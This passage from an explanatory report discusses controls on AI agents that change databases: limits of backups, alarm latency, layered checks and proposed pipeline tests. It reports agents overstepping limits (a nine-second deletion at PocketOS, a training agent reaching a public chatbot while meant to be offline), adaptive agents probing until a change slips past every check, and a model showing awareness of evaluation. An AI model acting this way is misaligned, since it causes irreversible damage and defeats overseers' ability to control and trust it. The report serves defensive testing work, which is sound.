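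Restoring from a backup works only if somebody notices the damage while a good copy still exists. If an agent altered 20 bookings a day for four months, and the oldest backup was three months old, that copy would already contain about a month of false values. The firm would also have to separate the false values from thousands of legitimate changes. And restoring a table doesn't recover a payment or undo the disclosure of one customer's address to another. Prevention matters most for those harms, and the firm should rely on permissions before any judge.

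Detection comes too late to stop a fast write such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. People also take time to respond to an alarm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An alarm can still prevent later damage, especially if it automatically suspends the agent's account instead of only sending a message.

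### What researchers have tested

The case for these controls rests mostly on their structure, because the experiments tested only parts of the system. Kaya and colleagues tested lists of forbidden patterns, Tagliabue and Greco a verifier, and Kodathala a gateway. Ang and colleagues tested branches, data flow rules and model judges separately, and Zhao did not test his audit method. None of these studies tested a complete database change pipeline, from the proposed file to the restored backup, against adaptive agents, though other studies may have.

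How well the controls work together depends on whether they miss the same changes, which testing each one separately doesn't show. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes will together miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but 10 per cent if both miss the same changes. An adaptive agent makes the worse case more likely, because it keeps trying until it finds a change that every check misses.

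Zhao outlines a test for the audit stage. Researchers would plant known violations among complete records, then remove fields or whole records, or shorten the agent's log and sign it again. They would count correct verdicts, false accusations and cases where the auditor rightly found the evidence inconclusive, and time each check.

Researchers could test the whole pipeline on an isolated copy of a database like the rental firm's, giving agents some ordinary tasks and some that are impossible to finish within the rules. They would record how often a harmful write reached the stand-in for production after one, ten and fifty attempts, and how many rows they could restore. Repeating the runs with one control removed at a time would show which controls mattered. They would also need to report how many ordinary tasks the agents completed, because otherwise a pipeline that refused everything would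 get a perfect score.

An agent that behaves well in such a test might not do so in real work. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of being aware that it was being evaluated. The researchers could partly allow for this by checking whether each control held when the agent tried to get past it, as well as counting how often it tried.
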